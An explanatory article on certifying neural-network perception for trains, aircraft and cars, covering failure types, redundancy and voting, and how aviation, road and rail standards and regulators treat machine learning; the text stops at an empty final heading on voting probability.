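# Safety assurance for neural-network perception in cars, trains and aircraft: redundancy, voting and predictable AI accelerators

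## What safety certification asks and why neural networks are hard to fit

Safety assurance means showing, before a vehicle carries anyone, that its systems are unlikely enough to hurt people. In aviation and rail, an authority or independent assessor examines the evidence before approval, a step known as certification. New car models must conform to national and international rules, but manufacturers follow the standards for safety electronics voluntarily, according to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from the aircraft, car and rail industries. All three industries ask for much the same evidence, and they wrote their rules for software whose behaviour engineers specify before they program it.

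Engineers began using neural networks in vehicles for tasks where nobody had managed to write such a specification, such as recognising a person on a track or a runway in haze. These tasks belong to the perception function, the part of a vehicle system that turns sensor data into statements about the surroundings. One proposal for making networks safe enough is to run several different ones and compare their outputs, on hardware that detects its own faults and always finishes its computations in time. Whether this can work depends on which failures can occur and which part of the proposal would catch each one.

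### The example: an obstacle detector on a freight train

Driverless metros have run since the 1980s, but in tunnels and behind platform doors, and without machine learning. On an open line, a person or a fallen tree may be on the rails, and for now a driver watches for them. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains*, work out how cameras could take over this task on an unstaffed freight train running at up to 120 km/h.

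A 512 by 512 pixel colour image from such a camera is a list of 786,432 numbers, three per pixel. The network passes this list through a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers (the weights), adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. Training fixes the weights beforehand by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs for labelled example images are close to the labels. The last layer outputs labels with positions. For example, a log entry in *RailVQA* (2026), a benchmark and framework for automatic train operation, contains the label "person", an identity number, and four pixel values that place a box in the image.

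People also stand on platforms, so a system that detects a person must also find the track to tell whether that person is an obstacle. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) describes the track detector of a driverless regional train, a network that labels each pixel of an image as track or not track. *RailSafeNet* (Valach and Gruber, 2025) describes a warning system for trams that uses the known distance between the rails, 1435 mm, to estimate how far a person is from them. If the rails are 100 pixels apart at the height in the image where the person is standing, and the person is 150 pixels from the nearer rail, the actual distance to that rail is a little over two metres.

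The detector reports "obstacle" or "no obstacle", with a distance, to the train's control computer, which applies the brakes if needed. Gleirscher and colleagues expect no special difficulty with the braking, because the reaction to a reported obstacle is ordinary logic that conventional methods can specify and verify. The difficulty is in classifying the pixels correctly, for example as a person.

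### The certification bargain

In certification, the manufacturer follows an expensive and heavily documented process, and in return the authority in effect accepts that the mistakes left in the design are too few to matter.

In a hazard analysis, engineers list the vehicle's functions, ask what happens if each one is lost or gives a wrong result, and grade the harm that could follow. For the train, the dangerous event is a report of "no obstacle" when an obstacle is there; a false alarm mostly causes delay. The grade of harm determines the assurance level, which sets how much rigour the standard requires. Aviation has Development Assurance Levels (DAL) from E, where a failure has no effect on safety, up to A, where it could be catastrophic. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, defines a catastrophic failure condition as one with multiple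 fatalities, usually with the loss of the airplane. Roads have Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL) from A to D, and railways have Safety Integrity Levels (SIL) up to 4. Gleirscher and colleagues put their detector at SIL 3, because a freight train that hits something endangers fewer people than a passenger train would. *SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026) cites an expert estimate that going from SIL 2 to SIL 3 may double the cost of development.

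A higher level mainly requires documents and tests. Engineers write requirements, break them down into finer ones, and link each of these to the code that fulfils it and the tests that check it. A reviewer can follow the links in both directions to find unimplemented requirements or unrequested code. The tests must also exercise the structure of the code. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) names the best-known criterion for this, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which comes from the airborne software standard DO-178C. MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

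If the brake logic is "(obstacle and on track) or red signal", four tests are enough. With an obstacle on the track and no red signal, the result must be "brake", and removing the obstacle must change it to "don't brake". With an obstacle beside the track and no red signal, the result must be "don't brake", and turning the signal red must change it to "brake". The criterion is meant to expose code that no requirement-based test reaches, since the requirements do not account for such code.

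All of this is directed at systematic faults, which are built in during design. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015), which amends the EU's rules for judging railway risk, defines a systematic failure as one that "occurs repeatedly under some particular combination of inputs". Such a fault has no failure rate of its own because failures depend on how often the triggering inputs occur, so the standards address it through requirements for the development process. Random hardware faults, such as a memory bit flipped by radiation or a worn-out circuit, occur at unpredictable times however careful the designer was. Engineers can estimate how often they happen, so the standards treat these faults quantitatively.

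In aviation, the customary limit on the probability of each potentially catastrophic failure condition is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one occurrence in a billion hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives it from a goal of less than one accident in ten million hours, divided equally among an assumed 100 such conditions on a large aircraft. Engineers average the probability over the operating life of all airplanes of the type, and the FAA wants such figures to supplement engineering judgement, not replace it. No single failure is allowed to be catastrophic, however improbable it is.

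The rail figures in the Commission's regulation are 10⁻⁹ per operating hour where a failure could lead directly to an accident that kills several people and typically affects many, and 10⁻⁷ where the accident typically affects very few but kills at least one. Each figure applies to one function of an electrical, electronic or programmable system. The regulation excludes purely mechanical systems and forbids using the figures as a target for a whole national railway. Gleirscher and colleagues adopt 10⁻⁷ for the detector. For roads, ISO 26262, the standard for failures of vehicle electronics, gives a target of 10⁻⁸ per hour for random hardware faults only at its top level, ASIL D.

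A system can therefore meet its numerical target and still have design faults. Under the Commission's regulation, meeting the target suffices only if safety and quality processes also control systematic faults. Gleirscher and colleagues, for example, require SIL 4 development for the conventional software around the detector, so they assume that this software has no remaining design faults and leave such faults out of the calculation.

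Road engineers revising ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018 found that this scheme did not cover accidents that happen when nothing has failed but a function handles a situation badly. A companion standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) now covers them. Delseny and colleagues describe one of its annexes, which uses automatic emergency braking as an example. Engineers use field data to find the rate of rear-end collisions without the system, require the hazard to be rarer than that, and calculate how many kilometres of driving data they need to show it.

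### Three ways the detector can fail

The train's detector can miss a person for three quite different reasons, and most of the confusion about redundancy comes from running them together.

| Failure | On the train | Remedy aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | The image is good, the computation is correct, and the network outputs "no obstacle" with a person on the track | Better training data; a different network, sensor or method as a check |
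| Hardware fault | A flipped bit changes a weight or an intermediate result, and "person" disappears from the output | Identical copies with a vote; error-correcting memory |
| Late result | "Person" reaches the control computer too late for the train to stop | A proven upper bound on computing time; protection from other tasks on the same chip |

A model error is a systematic fault. Show the network the same image tomorrow and it will miss the same person.

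Hardware faults deserve more attention than they usually get in discussions of neural networks. *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, by Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues at Mälardalen University and the aircraft maker Saab, points out that the chips for running networks often contain large buffer memories, so there are many bits that a fault could flip.

Late results are easy to overlook because laboratory accuracy tests don't measure delay. A train at 120 km/h covers 33 metres a second, so an answer that comes half a second late uses up about 17 metres of the distance available for braking. Engineers want to know the worst-case execution time, an upper bound on how long a computation can take on given hardware. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki's design tool allows a task to run only on processor cores for which such a bound exists.

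None of these remedies can replace another. A network with a proven time bound can still output "no obstacle" on time in every frame while someone is lying on the rails. The remedies can also conflict, because every extra copy or checker adds computing time. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki note that a checker running on the same core as the program it checks covers only systematic faults, and that it must run on a different core to cover random hardware faults.

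Bad weather fits the table poorly. Fog or snow can spoil every camera's images at once, which is a common-cause failure, where several parts fail from one shared cause. Gleirscher and colleagues rely on the sensors to detect that an image has no discernible shapes and on the train to make an emergency stop. That seems reasonable for dense fog, but it is less clearly enough for a light haze that leaves the image looking normal and hides only a distant figure.

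### Triple redundancy and what it repeats

Triple modular redundancy is the classic defence against random hardware faults. Three computers run the same program on the same input, and a voter compares their outputs and passes on any result that at least two of them agree on. *Resilience Design Patterns* (2016) explains that two computers are enough to detect an error, while a third makes it possible to correct one. Aircraft flight-control computers also use replicated units, with unanimity or a majority vote, according to *Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité* (2010).

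If a bit flips on one of the train's three boards, that board might report "no obstacle" while the other two report a person 180 metres ahead. The voter then outputs "person", the train brakes, and the faulty board restarts. The system would miss the person only if a second board also wrongly reported "no obstacle" before the first recovered.

That reasoning assumes that the boards fail independently. They may not if they share a power supply or input cable, or if a disturbance of the clock signal affects them all. *SafeLS* (2023) gives clock disturbances as a reason why plain copies are not enough at high integrity levels. Processors usually handle this with lockstep, in which two cores run the same computation and a comparator checks their results. The cores typically run a few clock cycles apart, so that one disturbance hits them at different points in the program and produces different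 errors.

The three boards can all fail on a harder picture, such as one of someone crouching between the rails in grey clothes, in a posture that hardly occurred in the training images. Because the boards hold the same weights and carry out the same arithmetic, if one wrongly reports "no obstacle", all three do. The vote is then unanimous but wrong, and the agreement carries no information about whether the track is clear. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) confirmed that its networks gave reproducible outputs, then skipped the experiment with two identical networks because it was expected to show only occasional bit flips.

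Copies of one program share all its mistakes, and programmers faced this problem long before neural networks. *Inherent Diversity in Replicated Architectures* (2015) traces the response to the 1970s, when researchers suggested diversity in design, meaning deliberate differences between the redundant parts. The train could use networks with different training data, or a second channel (a complete path from sensor to output) that uses no machine learning, which is the option Gleirscher and colleagues prefer. Diversity requires a more complicated voter, since two different networks will hardly ever draw exactly the same box around a person.

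The benefit of diversity depends on whether the different parts fail on the same inputs. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) calls this correlation the key factor. Using different chips and compilers is not enough to rule out shared failures. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki's protection does not cover design faults that recur in every implementation, and the absence of a posture from everyone's training data seems to be such a fault.

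### Where learned components break the bargain

The difficulty starts with the requirements document. "The detector shall report pedestrians on the track" cannot be tested until someone defines a pedestrian. A standing adult is easy, but the definition must also include a child, a wheelchair user, a worker bent over a rail and a person half hidden behind a mast, and it must exclude a life-size poster. The list has no natural end, which is why engineers turned to learning from examples. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics supplier, observe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the intended behaviour emerges implicitly from training instead of from "shall" statements. Tambon and colleagues conclude that a specification must now cover the data and the learning process as well as the code. But a data set consists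 of individual examples, and as *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) acknowledges in its plans for a driverless train, it cannot contain every corner case.

Neural networks also lack traceability from requirements to code. In the brake logic above, a reviewer can trace the words "on track" to a requirement. In a network, any one of the many weights may contribute a little to recognising a leg, a signal post and a shadow. Nobody can say which requirement, if any, a weight serves, so reviewers cannot apply the check for code that no requirement calls for.

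Structural coverage can expose unexplained behaviour in ordinary code, but it can't distinguish good testing from bad for a neural network. A network's code has few decisions in it; it multiplies and adds in the same order for every image. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that every input exercises all neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage.

That leaves performance, which engineers know only statistically because they cannot test every possible image. A network with fixed weights is deterministic, as Forsberg and colleagues stress, and gives the same output for the same image. But with 512 by 512 pixels and 2²⁴ possible colours for each, the number of possible images has about 1.9 million digits. Almost all of them are meaningless noise, but those a train camera could really deliver are still too many to test, and no one can list them. Engineers therefore test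 a sample and estimate an error rate.

Those rates are high by certification standards. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude from published reports that the probability of a misclassification is currently at least 0.02 for both neural networks and conventional image processing. They also assume that the train meets an obstacle or degraded images twice a day. A single detector with those figures would fail dangerously about 1.7 × 10⁻³ times an hour, roughly 17,000 times the target. The comparison is crude, because a train takes many pictures of the same obstacle and needs to classify only some of them correctly. But when successive pictures look alike, the extra pictures are unlikely to reduce the failure rate by four orders of magnitude. Removing the uncertainty by testing alone is also impractical. Gleirscher and colleagues cite an estimate that confirming an error probability of about 10⁻¹²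 would take some 10¹³ samples.

One fair objection is that certified vehicles already contain components with similar flaws, and Delseny and colleagues looked for examples. The Kalman filter, which estimates an aircraft's position from noisy measurements, also depends on empirical data, and regulators accept it under a standard written for that one use. However, it has only a few inputs and includes a physical model of motion. Modern processors are so complex that engineers treat them partly as black boxes, but confidence in them comes from long and widespread use, which a network trained for one kind of train does not have. Human drivers have no written definition of a pedestrian either, but railways manage them through detailed rules and a three-year safety cycle. A machine that takes over the driver's task of watching for pedestrians falls under the stricter rules for automatic systems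 instead. Whether that is fair is debatable, but a design fault in the machine would be present on every train in the fleet.

Testers of ordinary software divide the inputs into classes that the program treats alike and try a few from each. Delseny and colleagues thought it unclear how to find such classes for a neural network. Gleirscher and colleagues propose a geometrical method for the train. Two images of obstacles belong to the same class if one can change smoothly into the other while the network's output remains "obstacle" throughout. Testers draw random images from a large database until every class has turned up, and repeat this many times. They then suppose that they have overlooked some kind of obstacle with probability p, and calculate how many more runs would very probably have revealed it. If those runs reveal no new kind, they accept the list of classes as complete, at the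 chosen level of confidence.

This is the coupon collector's problem. A kind of obstacle with probability p takes 1/p draws on average to appear once, so one that makes up one in a million obstacle images needs about a million independent images. The database is the weaker point, because drawing more images from it cannot produce an obstacle that nobody photographed. The hazard calculation in the same paper also takes its misclassification probabilities from the literature rather than from a run of the proposed test.

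Model errors therefore fit the rules poorly. They are systematic by the Commission's definition, since they recur with the input, and the rules handle systematic faults through requirements on the development process. But no known process makes model errors negligible. Engineers do know the rate at which they occur, but the rules use rates for hardware faults. Gleirscher and colleagues include the misclassification probability in the same calculation as sensor and voter faults. They acknowledge that the European railway standards, which give credit for redundancy only against random hardware faults, cannot by themselves support certifying the result.

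## What aviation, road and rail rules say about redundancy

Safety engineers have long divided demanding functions between independent parts, each developed less rigorously than a single part would need to be. A design mistake in one part then does no harm unless the other part fails at the same time. There is no agreed way to show that a neural network meets the highest assurance level, and this practice seems to offer an alternative, which is to run two or three lower-grade networks so that the others can compensate if one fails. Aviation, road and rail rules all allow some version of this practice, but they differ on what counts as independent. Aviation regulators have also set a limit for machine learning that adding channels does not raise.

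### How aviation splits a level between parts

Suppose an airliner lands in fog by following a camera system that finds the runway with a neural network. If the system gave the wrong runway position without warning when the aircraft was just above the ground, the error could kill everyone on board, so a camera system working alone would need level A.

ARP4754B, the industry guideline for developing aircraft and their systems, gives engineers two ways to assign development assurance levels when several parts would all have to go wrong to cause an accident. Engineers list each set of parts whose combined errors would cause the failure, then choose one of the two ways to assign levels within that set. The scheme dates from the 2010 edition, ARP4754A.

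| Worst outcome | One part alone | First option for independent parts | Second option for independent parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One part at A, any others at C or higher | Two parts at B, any others at C or higher |
| Hazardous (the next grade down, such as fatal injuries to a few people) | B | One part at B, any others at D or higher | Two parts at C, any others at D or higher |

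The airliner could therefore combine a level A radio receiver, which follows the airport's landing beam, with a level C camera system, or it could combine two level B systems. Each part must still meet the level set by the worst effect its own error could have, so a camera system that also controlled the brakes might need a higher level than C. Even if the parts are split further, guarding against a catastrophic failure always requires one part at level A or two at level B.

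ARP4754A distinguishes two kinds of independence. Functional independence means the functions differ, so one mistaken requirement can't cause errors in both. Independence in item development means the hardware or software items have different designs, so their developers are unlikely to make the same mistake. The radio receiver and the camera system have both kinds, because one measures a beam and the other recognises a shape.

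Two camera networks are harder to judge. Their architectures may differ, but both teams started from the same instruction, to find the runway in an image. If they also used the same training pictures, neither network has been trained on the cases missing from them. Training data partly specifies what a network should do, as requirements do for ordinary software, so it seems right to treat shared data as a shared requirement, even though the scheme was not written with this case in mind.

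Running identical copies of a program does not lower the assurance level it must meet. Three flight-control computers running the same program help the manufacturer reach the 10⁻⁹ figure, but the program stays at level A because it is still one piece of software.

Some of this guidance is open to interpretation even for systems without machine learning. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) adds recommendations on parts of the guideline that engineers may need clarified before applying them.

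### The European ceiling for neural networks

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02) in March 2024. Manufacturers can use this concept paper to prepare an application before binding rules exist. The levels in its title describe how much authority the human keeps, from assistance to human-machine teamwork. They are separate from the assurance levels A to E, so a system that only assists a pilot can still be safety-critical.

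The guidance applies to ML constituents. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of a draft standard from the American and European aviation standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, defines an ML constituent as one or more models, with the data processing they need to run, treated as a single entity for assurance.

EASA will initially accept only constituents that contain no item at level A or B. It also rules out lowering the level of any item inside a constituent. Its reasons are that there is little operating experience with its guidance and that, for several demanding objectives, there is not yet an accepted way to show compliance at the highest levels. EASA intends to revisit the limit once it has more experience.

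Suppose the runway system has three different networks and a voter, all in one constituent that needs level C. The manufacturer must then develop every network to level C, and can't use level D on the grounds that two networks would outvote a third that erred. The voter may well make the system safer, but it doesn't reduce the work required to develop each network.

If the networks sit in separate constituents, EASA allows the safety analysis to give those constituents different levels. The applicant proposes the boundaries but would still have to show that the constituents are independent. Two networks trained on the same photographs would be poor candidates, wherever the boundaries were drawn.

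Combining EASA's limits with the ARP4754A options gives the following results for a function whose failure would be catastrophic.

| Arrangement | Level the networks need | Within EASA's initial limits? |
|---|---|---|
| One network alone | A | No |
| Three networks and a voter in one constituent | A for every item | No |
| Two independent networks in separate constituents | B for both, or A for one and at least C for the other | No |
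| One network beside an independent conventional channel at level A | At least C | Yes, in principle |

Under the current guidance, no combination of networks alone can perform a function whose failure could be catastrophic. The system must include one conventional channel at level A or two at level B, and a network can then be added at level C. This arrangement helps least at airstrips without a landing beam, which is where engineers most want a network. An airport with a landing beam already has a conventional way to guide the aircraft down, but at these airstrips the manufacturer would first have to find another level A method, perhaps satellite navigation with a terrain database, and show that it is good enough.

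The requirements are less strict for hazardous failures. The second option requires two independent parts at level C, where networks are allowed. In principle, two networks could therefore together perform a function that neither would be allowed to perform alone. An authority might not accept two camera networks as independent, but the case would probably be much easier to make for a camera network and a radar network.

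### What an outside channel can make up for

A conventional channel outside the constituent can bring a second kind of relief, which EASA calls safety risk mitigation. One suggested form is a monitor that checks the network's output and, if it looks wrong, shuts off the learned part and switches to a traditional backup. The safety assessment must also cover this arrangement, and may lead to requirements for the backup to be independent of the constituent.

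Applicants may use such a layer to compensate for only partly meeting the objectives on explainability or on learning assurance, which is the evidence that developers found and corrected the errors in the training process. They may not use it to excuse gaps in the safety assessment, so they still have to analyse what happens when the network is wrong.

The monitor also needs a criterion for when to act. EASA expects systems to detect inputs from outside the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. A simple range check can do this for a few numerical inputs. EASA acknowledges that images are much more complicated, and suggests special detectors for pictures unlike the training data. Such a detector could catch a runway photographed in a sandstorm. But if the network placed the runway 40 metres too far left in an ordinary-looking picture taken in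 permitted weather, the detector would have no basis for flagging it. Catching that error requires a channel with its own estimate of the runway's position.

Safety assessments do not give ordinary software a failure rate. When a neural network's safety assessment has to be quantitative, however, EASA asks for performance metrics that give a conservative estimate of how often each kind of failure occurs, though it concedes that relating probabilities in machine learning to safety analysis is difficult. Once each network has an error rate, an engineer might multiply two of them to get a very small number, which is valid only if the networks fail independently. The existing process guards against this mistake with common mode analysis, a search for causes that could make several parts fail together, and EASA keeps as close to that process as it can.

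### A draft standard up to level C

The European and American standards bodies are writing a joint standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, to give manufacturers a recognised process for developing ML constituents. Its first issue covers levels C and D, and only models that developers train offline on labelled examples and leave unchanged in service. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the working group, which includes regulators, did not agree on even initial guidance for levels A and B.

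Redundancy may be of no use to applicants under the draft ED-324, depending on whether its level C limit applies to a whole function or to the items within it. According to the slides by SAE International and EUROCAE, nobody can use the standard if the "outcome" of the hazard analysis is higher than item level C. But a hazard analysis grades the failure of a whole function, and engineers assign levels to items later, once they have chosen an architecture. Two level C networks could share a hazardous-grade function if the limit applies to items, but not if it applies to the function. The same slides give the overall scope as "up to DAL C", which fits either reading, so the final wording will need to resolve the ambiguity.

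The slides also show that neural networks fit the old categories awkwardly. Once a model is in service, the committee regards it as software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It classes failures of the supporting sensors, graphics processors and memory as random hardware failures. This matches the distinction between model errors and hardware faults. But the committee also defines machine-learning safety in terms of performance thresholds and accepted error, and a runway detector that is wrong in one image out of a thousand is hard to classify as simply correct.

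The draft is more permissive than EASA for ground-based air traffic control systems, which have their own grading scales. According to the slides, the draft covers grades SWAL 2 and AL 3. EASA excludes both, and lists them as equivalent to aircraft level C.

The publication date of ED-324 has slipped repeatedly. An earlier version of the working group's page gave a target of 31 December 2025. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and had moved its target to June 2026. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, the current version of that page, lists ED-324 as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with use cases and supporting information to follow in mid-2027. Manufacturers therefore still have no finished industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, even at level C.

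### European rulemaking in 2026

EASA is also turning its guidance into regulation. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The consultation ran for three months, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. This notice is generic, and a second is to carry its framework into the regulations for each aviation domain. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned the second notice for 2026. EASA (2026) listed only the first notice when it summarised its recent work for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that September.

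EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The new issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, and to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. It also covers advanced automation, where the responsible human may be far away or absent. Redundancy is more pressing there, because a pilot who can look out of the window is currently one of the most useful independent channels.

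According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog's summary of the opening chapters, Issue 03 would allow a one-level reduction for a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall. An EASA board would judge each case, the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures, and no level could fall below a set minimum. If the blog is right, a manufacturer could earn the reduction without redundancy, using a single network and no voter. This is weak evidence, though, because it is a second-hand account of a draft, and the final text may well differ.

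### The American case-by-case route

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has not set a comparable limit. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it starts with individual applications. A manufacturer brings the FAA a concrete project, and they record in an "issue paper" how the project will show compliance. The FAA wants to start with low-risk functions and static models and write general rules later. An early case was a small level D network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes.

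This process does not forbid a manufacturer from proposing several networks and arguing for a lower level, but the early signs are not encouraging. In the Collins case, the FAA gave the network no relief for being only one component of a larger system.

Bezzecchi and colleagues also list the characteristics that the FAA wants applicants to turn into requirements: the model's precision, its behaviour inside and outside its design domain, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small input changes, and the completeness of its data. These characteristics all describe a single model, so none measures whether two models are wrong on the same inputs, which an applicant relying on redundancy would most need to show.

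The FAA thinks the draft of ED-324 concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the trained model that flies. For redundancy, the FAA's emphasis seems better. Two teams can each follow an excellent process and still produce networks that miss the same runway, and only tests of the finished networks on the same pictures would reveal this shared failure. But testing finished networks brings back the problem of sample size, and the FAA's list does not include a method for showing very low error rates.

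Neither the US nor Europe has settled how to certify machine-learning functions in aircraft. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US project that ran from 2021 to 2024, notes continuing uncertainty about how to do so with confidence. Separate aviation guidance on multicore processors and complex hardware addresses late results and hardware design, but does not relax any requirements for model errors.

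### Road vehicles: splitting ASIL D

Of the three industries, car makers have the most explicit rule on redundancy. Suppose a hazard analysis assigns ASIL D to the requirement that a self-driving car on a motorway detect a stationary vehicle ahead in time to brake. Part 9 of ISO 26262 lets engineers replace this requirement with two redundant ones, at least one of them at a lower level, a step called decomposition. ASIL D can become C plus A, B plus B, or D plus QM (ordinary quality management with no special safety process). Engineers record the original level in brackets, as in "ASIL B(D)".

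A car maker could therefore develop a camera channel and a lidar channel (which measures distance with laser pulses) to ASIL B each, and claim ASIL D for the pair. Unlike the aviation rules, the road rules set no special ceiling for machine learning. But each channel must be able to satisfy the original requirement by itself. If the camera detects stationary cars and the lidar only measures the distance to cars the camera has found, the pair would not qualify, because the lidar would not detect a car the camera missed.

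The two channels must also be sufficiently independent. Engineers show this by analysing dependent failures, looking for faults that could spread from one channel to the other and single causes that could disable both. ISO 26262 suggests checking for shared power supplies, shared input data, components of the same type, and common tools or processes, among other things. For two neural networks, the analysis would also have to cover the images both teams used, the instructions they gave labellers, and any pre-trained network from which both started. All of these may lack examples of, say, a vehicle lying on its side across two lanes, in which case both networks could fail to detect one.

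ISO 26262 treats identical copies much as aviation rules do. Duplicating a device or a program generally doesn't justify a lower ASIL unless analysis shows that the copies are sufficiently independent or that common causes of failure lead to a safe state. Two copies of one network processing the same image could hardly meet either condition.

Decomposition reduces the rigour required in developing each part, but the ASIL D target for random hardware faults still applies to the whole function. Engineers must also test the combined channels to ASIL D.

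When a requirement is split into D plus QM, the part developed to ASIL D must meet the original requirement on its own. Designers like this split because it seems to free the neural network from safety requirements. The network does the difficult recognition at QM, and a simple conventional checker, developed to ASIL D, is meant to catch its errors. But a checker that tests only whether the network's output is plausible, for instance whether a reported car has a sensible size, can reject false detections without catching real cars that the network missed. To catch those, the checker must detect stationary vehicles itself, which is the difficult task the neural network was chosen for.

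A checker can have an easier task than the network it checks. It may only need to detect that something solid is in the lane, not tell a lorry from a bus, and a distance sensor and some geometry can often do this without machine learning. The simpler check will probably cause false alarms, and needless hard braking on a motorway is itself dangerous. False alarms are therefore a more serious problem for cars than for freight trains, where they mostly cause delay.

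A more fundamental objection than the choice of split is that ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and a model error is not a malfunction. Developing the model's software to ASIL B would ensure that its arithmetic is correct, but would not show how often the model misses a vehicle lying on its side. Decomposition therefore mainly reduces the work of getting the software right, which was never the hard part.

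### Road vehicles: errors without a fault

ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, covers those errors, along with hazards that arise from an incomplete specification. Triggering conditions are the circumstances that expose such a weakness. For the motorway car, one might be low sun behind a white lorry.

Engineers sort driving situations into four groups by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They use analysis and redesign to shrink the group of known hazardous situations. They use road tests, simulation and monitoring in service to find unknown hazardous situations, which then move into the known group. The manufacturer can release the car when it has good evidence that the remaining risk from both known and unknown hazardous situations is acceptable.

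Such weaknesses have no ASILs to decompose. A second channel counts only to the extent that it lowers the remaining risk, and the manufacturer has to provide evidence that it does. Assessing the remaining risk suits a neural network better than decomposing ASILs, but it takes much more work. To show with 95% confidence that a hazardous miss happens less than once in a million kilometres, engineers need about three million kilometres of representative driving without a single miss. Adding a lidar channel may make such a result more likely, but it doesn't automatically reduce the distance required, because the test covers the whole system, including anything both channels miss.

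ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, connects the two standards for vehicles that contain AI. It covers errors in a model's output as well as systematic and hardware faults, and it describes a life cycle for data sets alongside the one for the model. The manufacturer assembles the results into an assurance argument, which links each safety claim to its evidence. Redundant and diverse designs are among the measures that can support this argument. But the document is used together with ISO 26262 and has no separate scheme for using three networks to justify a lower ASIL. It is also a publicly available specification, which requires less agreement to publish than a full international standard.

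### Rail: two channels and one program

Railway signalling has relied on redundant channels for decades, and EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related electronic signalling systems, describes how to use them. Its highest safety integrity level, SIL 4, applies to functions whose tolerable rate of dangerous failure is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per hour. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, no single random hardware fault may make the system unsafe.

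One permitted way to achieve this is composite fail-safety. At least two independent items perform the function, and the train may proceed only if enough of them agree. The system must also detect a dangerous fault in one item and neutralise it before a second item can fail. Suppose each of two computers develops a dangerous fault once in 100,000 hours, and the system finds and neutralises it within an hour. A first fault then occurs in one of the two at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the chance that the other computer fails during the following hour is 10⁻⁵. The pair therefore fails dangerously at a rate of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which meets the SIL 4 limit, although each computer alone would exceed that limit by a factor of a thousand.

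Each step of that calculation assumes that faults arrive one at a time, as they do when memory chips wear out. But a model error has been in the network since training. If both networks miss the same worker, the system had no earlier first fault to find and no hour in which to neutralise it.

The two computers also do not lower the integrity level required of their software. If both run the same program for a SIL 4 function, that program needs SIL 4 development. EN 50128, for many years the software standard for railway signalling, highly recommended diverse programming at SIL 3 and SIL 4, which means writing several versions of a program to the same specification. It listed diversity as one of the techniques for reaching those levels, whereas aviation and road engineers can use diversity to justify a lower level.

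Railway rules can relax the requirements on whole functions that back each other up. Under EN 50126-2, which covers methods for safety analysis, engineers divide the tolerable rate of a hazard among the functions that could contribute to it. If the hazard arises only when two functions both fail, each can have a higher tolerable failure rate, and its SIL follows from that rate. The engineers must demonstrate that the functions are independent. The freight train's detector might use this route by combining a camera network with a laser scanner that detects solid objects by their geometry. With two camera networks, independence would again be hard to prove.

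Lowering the SIL by one level can also save little work. EN 50128 recommended the same techniques for SIL 3 and SIL 4, and likewise for SIL 1 and SIL 2. Going from SIL 4 to SIL 3 would therefore hardly have changed the software work, and the main saving would have come from dropping to SIL 2. That fits the expert estimate that going from SIL 2 to SIL 3 may double the cost of development.

EN 50128 listed "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended from SIL 1 upwards. The entry concerned programs that diagnose and correct a system's faults while it is running, not programs that recognise people on a track, but people sometimes cite it as a ban on machine learning. EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023 and merged it with the standard for software on board trains, sets no binding requirements for selecting training data or for judging whether a trained network is good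 enough. A supplier who wants to use a network in a SIL 3 or SIL 4 function must therefore build a case largely from other material and persuade an independent assessor to accept it.

### What an accepted level proves

Anyone planning a product needs to know these rules, because they show which designs an authority or assessor is likely to accept. A manufacturer that did not first check EASA's present limits would waste years of work on a design that used three networks and a voter for landing in fog. The limits on networks are partly a result of negotiation. ED-324 omits Levels A and B because the working group could not agree on them. That disagreement is a sensible reason for caution, but it does not measure how often such networks fail.

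An assurance level reflects how carefully a part was developed. Experienced engineers judged that two level B parts could replace one level A part, but they were considering parts with written requirements, where two teams seldom make the same mistake in the same place. They did not base this judgement on data about neural networks. Two runway detectors from different companies could each satisfy every level C objective, pass a careful review of their independence, and still both mistake a snow-covered taxiway for the runway.

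## What probability theory says about voting among imperfect networks

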